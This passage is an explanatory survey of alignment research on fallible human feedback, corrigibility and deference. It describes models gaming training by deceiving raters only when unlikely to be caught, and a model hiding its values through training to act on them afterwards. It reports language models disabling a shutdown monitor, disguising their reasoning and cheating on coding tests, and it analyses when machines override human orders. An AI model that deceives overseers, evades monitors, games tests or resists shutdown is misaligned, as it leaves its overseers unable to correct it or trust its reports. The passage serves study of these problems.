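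Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined how to meet that condition in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Developers train a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people can tell the right answer.

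The reporter might learn to be a **direct translator**, which puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a **human simulator**, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

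As long as every label is correct, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. If the data includes one such theft that a person has mislabelled, the human simulator fits better. Careful labelling can therefore remove the human simulator's advantage, but it can't make the direct translator fit better. Some other factor, such as a preference for simpler or faster networks, has to determine which reporter training produces.

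Christiano had drawn a similar contrast in 2015 between two systems that label videos. Suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. A system that predicts people's labels might call it an apple, while a system that recognises objects roughly as people do would not. Christiano expected a search for the shortest program to find the first system, and a search for small circuits to find the second. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a related remedy, penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator can reuse the result, while a human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. The remedy fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating takes more computation than simulating a person.

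### Honest policies lose reward when raters err

Cotra applied the argument to a model's whole behaviour in a 2022 essay, *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*. She imagines a company rushing to train a very capable model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. The company handles safety mainly by rewarding behaviour that looks safe. The model learns how people train it and what they like to hear. Cotra's term for using this knowledge to get as much reward as possible is "playing the training game".

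If raters sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood or punish an unwelcome truth, a policy that is dishonest in just those cases earns more reward than one that is always honest. The company can look for these mistakes and correct them, so that training rewards dishonesty less often. The remaining rewards for dishonesty come from mistakes that nobody noticed, so training can also teach the model to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught.

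Cotra's argument applies even if the model doesn't care about reward for its own sake. A model with some other goal could play the training game because high reward keeps developers from changing it. In that respect her conclusion is broader than Wentworth's, since he expects the model to aim at the ratings themselves. Cotra doesn't rule out that honesty might be simpler to learn, or that a model might become honest early and stay that way, but she thinks a company in this position would have no good reason to rely on either possibility.

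### Whether simple values form first

Tyre argues for the same possibility in the dialogue. Early in training, a model has learned little about its raters, and rewards shape its behaviour one case at a time. "Don't hurt people" is easier to learn than "do whatever these raters will approve", so the model may learn it sooner. Raters usually punish harm, so later rewards would keep strengthening the first lesson. By the time the model has learned how the rating process works, concern for people may already help drive its behaviour.

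Tyre also suggests how such values might last. A model that understood its training would have a reason to protect its existing values. It could predict its raters' errors and go along with them so that training wouldn't change it, then act on its own values after training ended. Tyre calls the scenario bizarre, but it shows that a model could behave exactly like a predictor of raters throughout training and still care partly about people.

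Tyre acknowledges a difficulty with his proposal. The model has to generalise from its examples by the right amount. If it learns only that stabbing people with pine-handled knives is bad, it might consider stabbing them with birch-handled knives acceptable. If it instead generalises from every example to the process that produced the ratings, it no longer treats harm as bad in itself, and the examples give no protection once the raters can be fooled or controlled. Tyre hopes for something in between, such as respect for people's control over their own bodies.

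In reply, Wentworth distinguishes simple urges from planning. An urge guides behaviour in the kind of situation that produced it, while a general intelligence copes with unfamiliar situations by searching for plans that serve one of its concepts. The more general a model is, the more its behaviour depends on that concept and the less on urges left over from early training. People are a mixture of urges and planning, but Wentworth thinks they may be a poor guide to AI, because developers might keep training an AI long after it became generally capable. He allows that an AI might remain a mixture if it first became able to improve itself after training, for example because someone found better prompts.

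Tyre isn't convinced that general intelligence has to work this way. GPT-4 seemed general to him, but he guesses it was closer to a collection of overlapping habits than a planner with a single goal. In the end, he accepts Wentworth's reasoning as a good guess about very capable systems, but expects them to be strange in ways nobody predicted.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it, because raters rewarded movements that looked right from one camera angle. The network had learned from scratch, with no text about people, and there's no reason to think it had any concept of a rater. Systematic errors can therefore teach a model to exploit its raters without teaching it to predict them. A habit learned this way works only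 for the mistake that produced it. Wentworth and Cotra worry about a model that has a concept of its raters, because it could look for mistakes they had never made in training.

### Mislabelled digits

The argument so far is mostly about what training should produce in principle. Zack Davis questions how far it applies to real networks in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional conversation between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir argues that raters' mistakes push a model towards playing the training game. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but replies that image classifiers can learn from data in which wrong labels far outnumber right ones. She asks why, if that holds for future AI, biased ratings would cause a disaster instead of a small loss of performance.

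The evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added wrongly or randomly labelled images to sets of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 for each correctly labelled image. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the right answer makes up 10.9% of the labels for a given digit, and each wrong answer makes up 9.9%. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of everyday object, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

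In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues spread the errors less evenly. They used 20 noisy labels for each clean one and gradually favoured particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the two labels were almost equally frequent. It made little difference whether the favoured digit was one that networks easily confuse with the correct one.

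In the comments under Davis's post, Alex Turner cited these results as evidence that item 20 is not an obvious lethality. Wentworth replied that they fit item 20 well. He read the graph as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the leading wrong label became as common as the correct one. His explanation is that a network learns how often each label goes with each kind of image, but the experimenters count only its most probable label. If annotators call a 1 a 7 in 20% of cases, the network gives 7 a probability of about 20% and still outputs 1. So he thinks errors matter only where the wrong label is the most common one, and he takes item 20 to be about those cases, where most raters get the answer wrong.

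Turner objected that labeling a 1 as a 7 20% of the time is also a regular and easily described error. He argued that if item 20 were right, more of these errors should have noticeably hurt the network's performance on new images, and they did not. He also denied that a network repeating the majority label confirms Yudkowsky's larger claim. Wentworth himself thought the experiment provided little evidence for or against that claim.

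Some of the data don't fit Wentworth's rule that only the most common label matters. Turner pointed to the results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of image. Even with five random labels for every clean one, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong label, so under the rule the noise should have done no harm. But accuracy fell steadily as noise increased. On MNIST with α = 100, a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached only 40% accuracy, although the correct label was still the most common. The source of the noise mattered too. Mislabelled images from a related dataset reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about half as much as mislabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself, and pure visual static didn't reduce it.

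Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to ignore the noise, and a short calculation supports this. When the noise is evenly spread, the correct label leads each wrong one by 1/(1 + α) of all labels. As with flipped comparisons, the total number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, here (1 + α)². Only one label in 1 + α is clean, so the number of clean labels needed grows in proportion to 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore require about 4.6 times as many clean labels. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50 to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, or five times as many. Wentworth's rule thus describes well what a flexible network learns from plentiful data. With less data or a simpler network, less common errors also do damage.

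The rule also depends on which cases the network can tell apart. Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend on the digit but not on the individual image, so a network couldn't tell from a picture of a 1 whether its label was wrong. Suppose instead that a fifth of the 1s have a slanted stroke and that annotators label every one of those as a 7. The overall error rate is still 20%, but a good network will learn to label slanted 1s as 7s. Similarly, a rater who never tests programs on an empty list may make few errors overall but misjudge every program of one recognisable kind. Turner's reassuring result covers errors that can't be predicted from the image, so it doesn't apply to the errors in item 20, which a capable model can predict.

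Reinforcement learning also differs from classification because a policy chooses its own outputs, while a classifier has to label whatever image it receives. Training moves the policy towards outputs that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Rolnick and colleagues say they studied noise from a random process rather than from an adversary, and a policy under strong pressure to find high-scoring outputs acts somewhat like an adversary of its grader.

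### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Turner's other piece of evidence is closer to the problem of fallible raters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance. The small model's errors are systematic, because they depend on which questions are hard for it.

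Burns and colleagues measured the result with

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is the accuracy of the model named. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Students consistently did better than their teachers. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confident answers. The term let the student keep its own answer when it disagreed with the teacher. Changing the training method therefore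 made the student copy fewer errors, although the labels were no better.

The results were worst on the task of predicting people's preferences, which matters most for RLHF. No method worked well in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

Turner stressed that students kept improving as they grew larger, even with the same weak teacher. Wentworth argued that copied errors were still their main limitation, using approximate numbers he read off the graphs for the language tasks. The teacher was right on about 60% of questions, and the student disagreed with it on a tenth of those, which makes 6% of all questions. The teacher was wrong on the other 40%, and a mid-sized student gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, which adds another 28%. By this estimate, the student was wrong on 34% of questions,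 and most of those errors were copied from the teacher.

Another commenter replied that the student can share a mistake with its teacher without copying it. Some questions are hard for both models, and a student trained on correct labels would get some of them wrong too. If that student missed half of the questions that the teacher got wrong, those misses would be 20% of the total, and only 8 of Wentworth's 28 points would come from copying. It is fairer to compare the weakly trained student with the ceiling, which already allows for questions that a student would miss even with correct labels. By that measure, copying and other effects of the weak labels kept GPT-4 from closing about half of the gap on the language tasks, which is a large loss but smaller than Wentworth's calculation suggests.

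Turner also noted that larger students agreed less often with the teacher's errors, the opposite of what we would expect if greater ability mainly made a model better at predicting its supervisor. Turner was more worried by a different experiment in the paper, in which Burns and colleagues created artificial teachers. When the teacher's errors were easy for the student to predict, the student copied them heavily. The two findings are compatible. A large language model may have no existing concept of the mistakes a small one makes, which would make answering the question easier than imitating the teacher.

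A third contribution to the thread argued that larger models learn the task faster but may also learn to predict the supervisor's errors faster. If developers can stop training after a model has learned the task but before it has learned the errors, larger models should keep doing at least as well as smaller ones, although the gains may level off because training has to stop so early. But if size speeds up learning the errors more than learning the task, larger models could start to do worse.

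Later theoretical work has identified conditions under which a student improves on its teacher, and they support the idea that copying has to be difficult. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur consider a student that predicts a number and learns by minimising the average squared difference from its teacher's predictions. They assume that the functions the student can learn include the true one, and that any mixture of two functions it can learn is also one it can learn. With enough data, they prove that

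student's error ≤ teacher's error − remaining difference between student and teacher

where each quantity is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student ends up 0.05 away from the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most 0.15. The guaranteed improvement is exactly the amount by which the student failed to imitate its teacher. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label would have no remaining difference and no guaranteed improvement.

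Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan reach a similar conclusion for classification in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). In their account, a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making errors elsewhere. Mistakes on isolated examples surrounded by correctly labelled ones are much harder to fit without such errors than mistakes that cover a whole recognisable category, such as every program that fails on an empty list.

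The experiments with small teachers are therefore only partly reassuring. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have well-developed representations of human behaviour, while their own students may have had no representation of a small model's mistakes. Their students may therefore have avoided imitating the supervisor more easily than models trained by human raters will. They also point out that their students' pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the same tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability that was already there. A model trained to do things that no person can do would have fewer such examples to draw on.

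## The view that a model can come to value being corrected

Wentworth's selection argument compares finished models by how much reward each would earn. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, instead consider how rewards change a model during training. They expect a trained model to care mostly about what it was dealing with when it earned rewards, and less about the rewards themselves. If they are right, a model that often earned rewards by acting on corrections could come to value being corrected, even if some of the corrections were wrong.

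### Reward as reinforcement

Turner and Pope call their account shard theory. A shard, which they also call a "value", is an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. If this happens often enough, the person develops a lasting tendency to seek out friends.

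At no point did the person have to think about reward. Turner argued in 2022 that the same is true of neural networks. In the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, the update after the model writes output y in response to prompt x is

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(y | x)

The gradient is the direction of weight change that makes the output more probable. The advantage determines only how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. A positive advantage strengthens whatever produced the output, even if the model had no information about the advantage and did not produce the output in order to get it.

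Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The presses come while the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so they strengthen its tendency to pick trash up. Later, the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner questions whether the robot would then seize the button. Pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it, but nothing in the robot's history has made it want that. If the robot wants trash put away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash.

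Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He thinks such agents are possible. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it is will strengthen those thoughts, and Turner believes that some people do care about reward for its own sake. But he denies that reinforcement learning must produce such agents. Proofs that it finds the highest-scoring policy rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action. For example, a person won't learn to seek an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world if they never try it.

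Turner also answers the argument that training selects for reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for earning reward, reaching goals and reaching red objects. Selection alone can't determine which the agent will care about. But this answer is weaker when raters make mistakes because, as Wentworth argues, selection then favours approval over good work. Turner then has to rely on his other claim, that what a reward strengthens depends on what the model was already doing.

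Turner has since withdrawn part of the original argument. He had reasoned that an agent learns about reward late, after rewards have given it other values. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward and raters before they receive their first reward. In 2025 Turner accepted that RLHF might well strengthen thoughts about reward in such a model. He also suggested that a model might pursue reward because its training text describes clever AIs as always doing so. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

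### How a value placed on correction could form

Pope thinks developers should imitate the process by which people acquire values, because nobody can list everything those values contain. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter also reproduces details nobody thought to ask for, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. Pope thinks brains and language models are closely similar because both learn mainly by prediction and are then steered by a smaller amount of reward. Critics of the theory point to twin studies, which suggest that people inherit some of their biases instead of learning them all.

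The same account can apply to a model that writes programs. A user objects that a function fails on an empty list. The model rereads the function, finds that the user is right, fixes it and earns a reward. The update strengthens whatever led to the fix, which may include treating the objection as information and checking it. Later objections concern an essay and then a proof, and the model keeps earning rewards by taking them seriously. Its training text also describes scientists who retract results and programmers who ask for reviews, so the rewards can build on a concept of correction the model already has. Eventually, it might ask for a review without being prompted.

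Shard theory explains how a model could come to value being corrected, but not why it would learn that value rather than submissiveness, since giving in to anyone who objects would earn the same rewards.

Like Tyre, Turner thinks early values can influence later training. An AI that cares about bananas and can predict how training will change it would steer that training to keep its interest in bananas. A model that valued correction would have a similar reason to avoid becoming one that hides its mistakes. But the same mechanism would make a bad early value hard to remove. Valuing correction is unusual because a model can only act on it by letting people change its other values. A corrigible model would also have to let overseers remove the value itself.

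### Why the feedback need not be flawless

Turner describes a liking for candy as thousands of small rules, such as grabbing candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry and salivating at the word "candy". Someone who stopped salivating at the word would still like candy. In his main story about AI, developers reward an agent 50 to 1,000 times for approaching diamonds. If someone accidentally rewards the agent for turning around near a wall, it becomes slightly more likely to turn around near walls. The agent can have a few such habits and still care strongly about diamonds.

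He also compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about being judged hardworking. If the second child is clever enough, the mother has to correctly judge every plan the child could think of, because a plan that fools her serves the child as well as honest work does. The first child may still overestimate a bad plan and choose it, but has no reason to look for plans that fool the mother. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner concludes that grading every conceivable plan correctly is both extremely hard and unnecessary, and that rewards only have to be good enough in the situations that come up in training.

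This reasoning deals well with accidental labeling errors, but less well with systematic ones. In a discussion of the diamond story, a critic objected that unintended shards can exploit simple, systematic errors in the labels. Turner replied that anyone who calls such errors fatal must explain what they would train into the agent that correct labels would not. As a modest example, a rater who never tests empty lists would regularly reinforce the habit of ignoring them, even in a model that doesn't want approval. Turner distinguishes between wanting reward and finding unintended ways to earn it, such as writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect.

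Another critic doubts that the agent would learn to think if its training were only about diamonds. The broader training needed to teach it to think would also reward many other internal goals. The theory is also hard to test because Turner and Pope's original account doesn't define a shard mathematically, so researchers can't count the shards in a network.

### Christiano's basin of corrigibility

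Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) offers a different reason to think that imperfect training might be good enough. Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe a system that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He imagines a system that tries, with each action, to do what its overseer currently wants. Overseers want the system to stop when they press the off switch, and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano thinks a system can learn this much without an accurate picture of everything they want, because recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan. Yudkowsky has suggested that this only seems easy from a human point of view.

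An ordinary agent with a slightly wrong goal tends to build successors that share the goal, so the error persists. A roughly corrigible agent may be slightly wrong about what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would prefer it to have a better understanding, so it helps to improve that understanding. Agents that start with different errors therefore move towards the same result. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. He contrasts the corrigible agent with one that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. A small difference in those values could make that agent and its overseer adversaries.

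Suppose a roughly corrigible model tells its rater that the rater never tests programs on an empty list. If the rater adds the test, later rewards become more accurate. But if reporting the gap lowers the model's score, the update makes such reports rarer, whatever the model would have preferred. The basin therefore depends on what the overseers do with the model's help and on what they reward. A critic of the idea argues that if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and trained on that measure, the system would become and stay corrigible. No such measure exists, because corrigibility depends partly on motives, which are hard to measure.

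Christiano admits the argument is informal and that some small changes to a system would push it out of the basin. He also says that learned corrigibility can't protect a system from failures in its learning, such as mistakes in unfamiliar situations. He would rely on adversarial training for those, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them. Yudkowsky fears that a system could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people and then behave in extreme ways as it becomes more intelligent. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, agrees that a basin probably exists, but he doubts that training a model to satisfy people's immediate preferences would put it in that basin.

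### What wrong corrections reward

The table shows three dispositions that earn the same reward when a correction is right but different rewards when it is wrong. The rewards are made up for a thought experiment. In each case, a rater asks for a change to a program and insists on it. Each number is the reward for the model's response.

| Correction | Cares about the work | Values correction | Predicts the rater |
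|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Makes the change: 1 | Makes the change: 1 | Makes the change: 1 |
| Wrong, and the rater rewards accepting it | Keeps the correct program: 0 | Objects, then makes the change: 1 | Makes the change: 1 |
| Wrong, and later results expose the mistake | Keeps the correct program: 1 | Objects, then makes the change: 0 | Keeps the correct program if it foresees the check: 1 |

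Wrong corrections can therefore favour deference or work against it, depending on what the developers reward afterwards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 corrections are wrong and later results expose 30 of them. The model that cares about the work earns a total reward of 930, and the model that values correction earns 970. If results expose 70 instead, the first model earns 970 and the second earns 930. A model that always knows which mistakes will be exposed earns 1,000 either way.

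Imperfect foresight helps only when checks are hard to predict with a simple rule. A model that predicts correctly in 80% of the wrong cases earns 980 in both examples, more than either of the other two models. If results expose only five mistakes, it still earns 980, but the model that always gives way earns 995. If results expose every mistake, the model that cares about the work earns the full 1,000 without making any predictions. Predicting the rater helps most when developers catch about half of the mistakes and the model can tell which ones they will catch.

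In the second row of the table, a model that accepts a correction without objecting gets as much reward as one that objects first, and more if the rater dislikes objections. To strengthen the habit of objecting, developers would have to reward a good objection separately from the change that follows it.

A shard theorist can reply that the table compares three finished models, while training can only strengthen what a model already does. To learn to predict its rater, a model must already be able to predict the rater to some extent, must sometimes act on its predictions and must earn more when it does. Suppose it acts on them in a share p of its outputs and earns g more on average by doing so. In the simple two-strategy setting that Rad and colleagues used for right and wrong outputs,

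rate of change of p ∝ g × p²(1 − p)²

If p is zero, prediction never develops, and if the predictions are too inaccurate to raise the reward, g is negative and p falls. If g is positive and constant, p takes about 76 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 50% as from 10% to 50%. During that time, rewards for behavior common to all the strategies can strengthen an interest in the work or in correction.

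The reply is strongest for a network that starts out knowing nothing about people. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about what pleases readers, so it probably starts with some ability to predict its raters' responses and some tendency to act on those predictions. In that case the equation implies a delay, and how much the delay matters depends on how long training continues and how strong the model's other values have become.

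### Corrigibility by design

Shard theory and Christiano's basin both depend on what a model happens to learn. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) instead rewrites the agent's goal so that the best way to pursue it includes accepting updates, which are changes to the goal or orders to shut down.

In Hudson's main example, an agent moves around a grid towards a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables those requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If developers forbid refusal, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes out of its way to trigger requests. Developers could also penalise pressing the button, but in a more complicated world they can't list every way of blocking a request.

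Hudson's solution begins by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost, so that paying to block them is never worthwhile. Each action a now comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them, and the agent's reward for acting in situation s becomes

new reward = Q(s, a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q is the total future reward the agent expects under its original goal, and δ is a small bonus. The Q term assumes refusal even when the agent accepts, so the agent loses nothing by accepting. With made-up numbers, a shutdown request on half of the direct trips and δ = 0.01, the choices look like this:

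| Route | Response to requests | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuses | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Direct | Accepts | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Presses the button first | Refuses | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Presses the button first | Accepts | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked. It gains nothing by triggering a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives. It also considers only the immediate reward, which it receives when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, so changing its goal or its evaluator can't raise that reward.

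Hudson proves that, until the first request, an agent that pursues the new goal optimally performs as well on the original goal as before. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has.

The method also requires developers to designate the channels through which updates can arrive. The agent remains free to resist changes that come by any other route. In one of the experiments, the intended behaviour includes disabling a shutdown tile that isn't a designated channel. Whoever controls a designated channel can redirect the agent, and Hudson warns that they might do so to serve private interests. Blocking a channel must also have some downside for the agent. Otherwise, the new goal gives the agent no strict reason to leave the channel alone. Finally, the agent needs to experience updates that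 don't take effect so that it can learn the value of refusing them. Hudson suggests ignoring some updates during training even when the agent has accepted them.

None of this repairs a faulty original goal. If the agent learned Q from a rater who never tests programs on an empty list, it will still write programs that fail on empty lists, although it will let developers change its goal. It will accept harmful updates as readily as good ones, because δ doesn't depend on their quality. In the table of corrections, a model lost reward when it accepted a wrong correction and later results exposed the mistake. Under Hudson's formula, an update's consequences can't count against accepting it, so the agent doesn't learn from bad updates to resist them. The agent also gains nothing by telling its developers that it needs correcting, so it is corrigible without valuing correction.

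In the grid experiment, agents trained on the new goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In another experiment, agents picked fruit and received updates to leave the unripe fruit alone. Large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well there as the transformation.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, because their underlying goal was still to pass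 the tests. Hudson hasn't yet trained a language model on the transformed reward, so these results show only how models respond to instructions.

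## The view that corrections are evidence about what people want

On this view, a machine should try to do what a person wants while staying unsure what that is, and it should treat the person's orders, ratings and objections as evidence. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, developed the idea with several colleagues. They showed that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. That reason can weaken as the machine learns, because it depends on how unsure the machine is and how often it expects people to be wrong.

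### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the machine starts with only a probability for each set of preferences the human might have. The machine doesn't adopt the human's preferences as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

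Because the human and the machine share a reward, the human gains by teaching the machine what she wants. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, a machine that assumes people simply make what they like best infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a machine that interprets her choice as teaching makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. The machine therefore needs a model of how people choose before it can learn from what they do.

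### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game about correction comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an act that is worth U to a human. The human knows U and the machine doesn't. The machine can

- act without asking, which is worth U,
- switch itself off, which is worth 0, or
- propose the act and let the human decide, which is worth U if the human allows it and 0 if the human presses the off switch.

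If the human never makes a mistake, letting the human decide is never worse than the other two options, because the human allows the act when it helps and stops it when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better as long as the machine thinks the act could turn out either way.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 6. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth

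0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

So the machine defers as long as e is below 0.4. If it then learns more and becomes 90% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 0.1. With equal stakes on both sides, the machine lets the human decide when the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine's own best guess.

The table applies this to two raters, one who errs 5% of the time and one who errs 30% of the time.

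| Machine's confidence that the act is good | Acting | Deferring to the careful rater | Deferring to the careless rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 6 |

At 60% confidence, the machine would defer to either rater. At 90%, it would defer only to the careful one. An order to stop from the careless rater would lower its confidence only to 79%, which still favours acting, while the same order from the careful rater would lower it to 32%.

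The kind of mistake a person makes also matters. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the human's error rate depend on whether the act is good. A machine that is 90% confident that an act is good would override someone who stops 12% of good acts, even if that person never allows a bad one. It would still defer to someone who never stops a good act but allows 90% of bad ones, although that person's oversight is almost worthless.

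Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. The chance that this human allows the act is σ(U/T), where σ is the logistic function and T measures how erratic the human is. Someone who errs 10% of the time when 10 is at stake errs about 45% of the time when only 1 is at stake. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v,

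incentive to defer = v × average slope of the human's response − |m| × chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess

The slope is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U. The first term is the value of what the human knows, and the second is the machine's expected loss if overruling happened at random. A machine that is certain of U has v = 0, so it has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

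Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the machine permanently unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty made the machine more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Using a rater's mistakes without exploiting them

A machine in an assistance game predicts its raters' mistakes, as Wentworth and Cotra expect a capable model to do, but it uses those predictions to serve the raters' preferences. Suppose it predicts that a rater will never test programs on an empty list. The rater's approval then carries no information about empty lists, so the machine checks that case itself. A model that aimed for approval could use the same prediction to leave a bug in that case. Hudson objects that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to serve the human's preferences,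 and nobody has solved the problem of building one.

The machine also defers only as a means to learn what people want. It stops deferring when the information it expects to gain no longer makes up for the rater's mistakes, whereas a model that valued correction for its own sake would seek it even when it had nothing to learn.

The machine also needs information about how reliable each rater is. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that this information is available in advance. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) has the machine plan which rater to ask and when, since reliable raters may cost more. It assumes that all the raters want the same thing, so any disagreement between them comes from error.

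### How obedience declines with learning

In the off-switch game, the machine's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a machine that learns from a series of orders. After each order, it infers what the human probably wants and does whatever serves those wants best, even if that differs from the order. They prove that if the human sometimes gives wrong orders, and the machine's model of the human is correct, the best such machine serves the human better than one that always obeys.

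The machine gains this benefit only by disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions, it became less obedient as it learned, until it obeyed only when the order was the best action. The more erratic the human was, the more the machine eventually gained by disobeying, but the longer it took to learn enough to do so.

Milli and colleagues then gave the machine a wrong model of the human. When its list of things the human might care about was too short, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. Suppose a user wants readable programs, but the machine's list includes only correctness and speed, and it assumes that faster is better. If the user asks for a slower, more readable version, nothing on the list explains the request, so the machine treats it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant items to the list did much less harm. The machine became more obedient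 than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

A machine can sometimes detect that its list of possible preferences is incomplete. Milli and colleagues consider a machine that acts on the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. This machine should obey a first order whenever some set of preferences on its list would make that order the best one. If it often finds that it would have refused a first order, the list is probably missing something. They had the machine obey ten orders while it checked for this, and keep obeying if the check suggested that something was missing. This machine did better than one without the check when items were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

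### Fully updated deference

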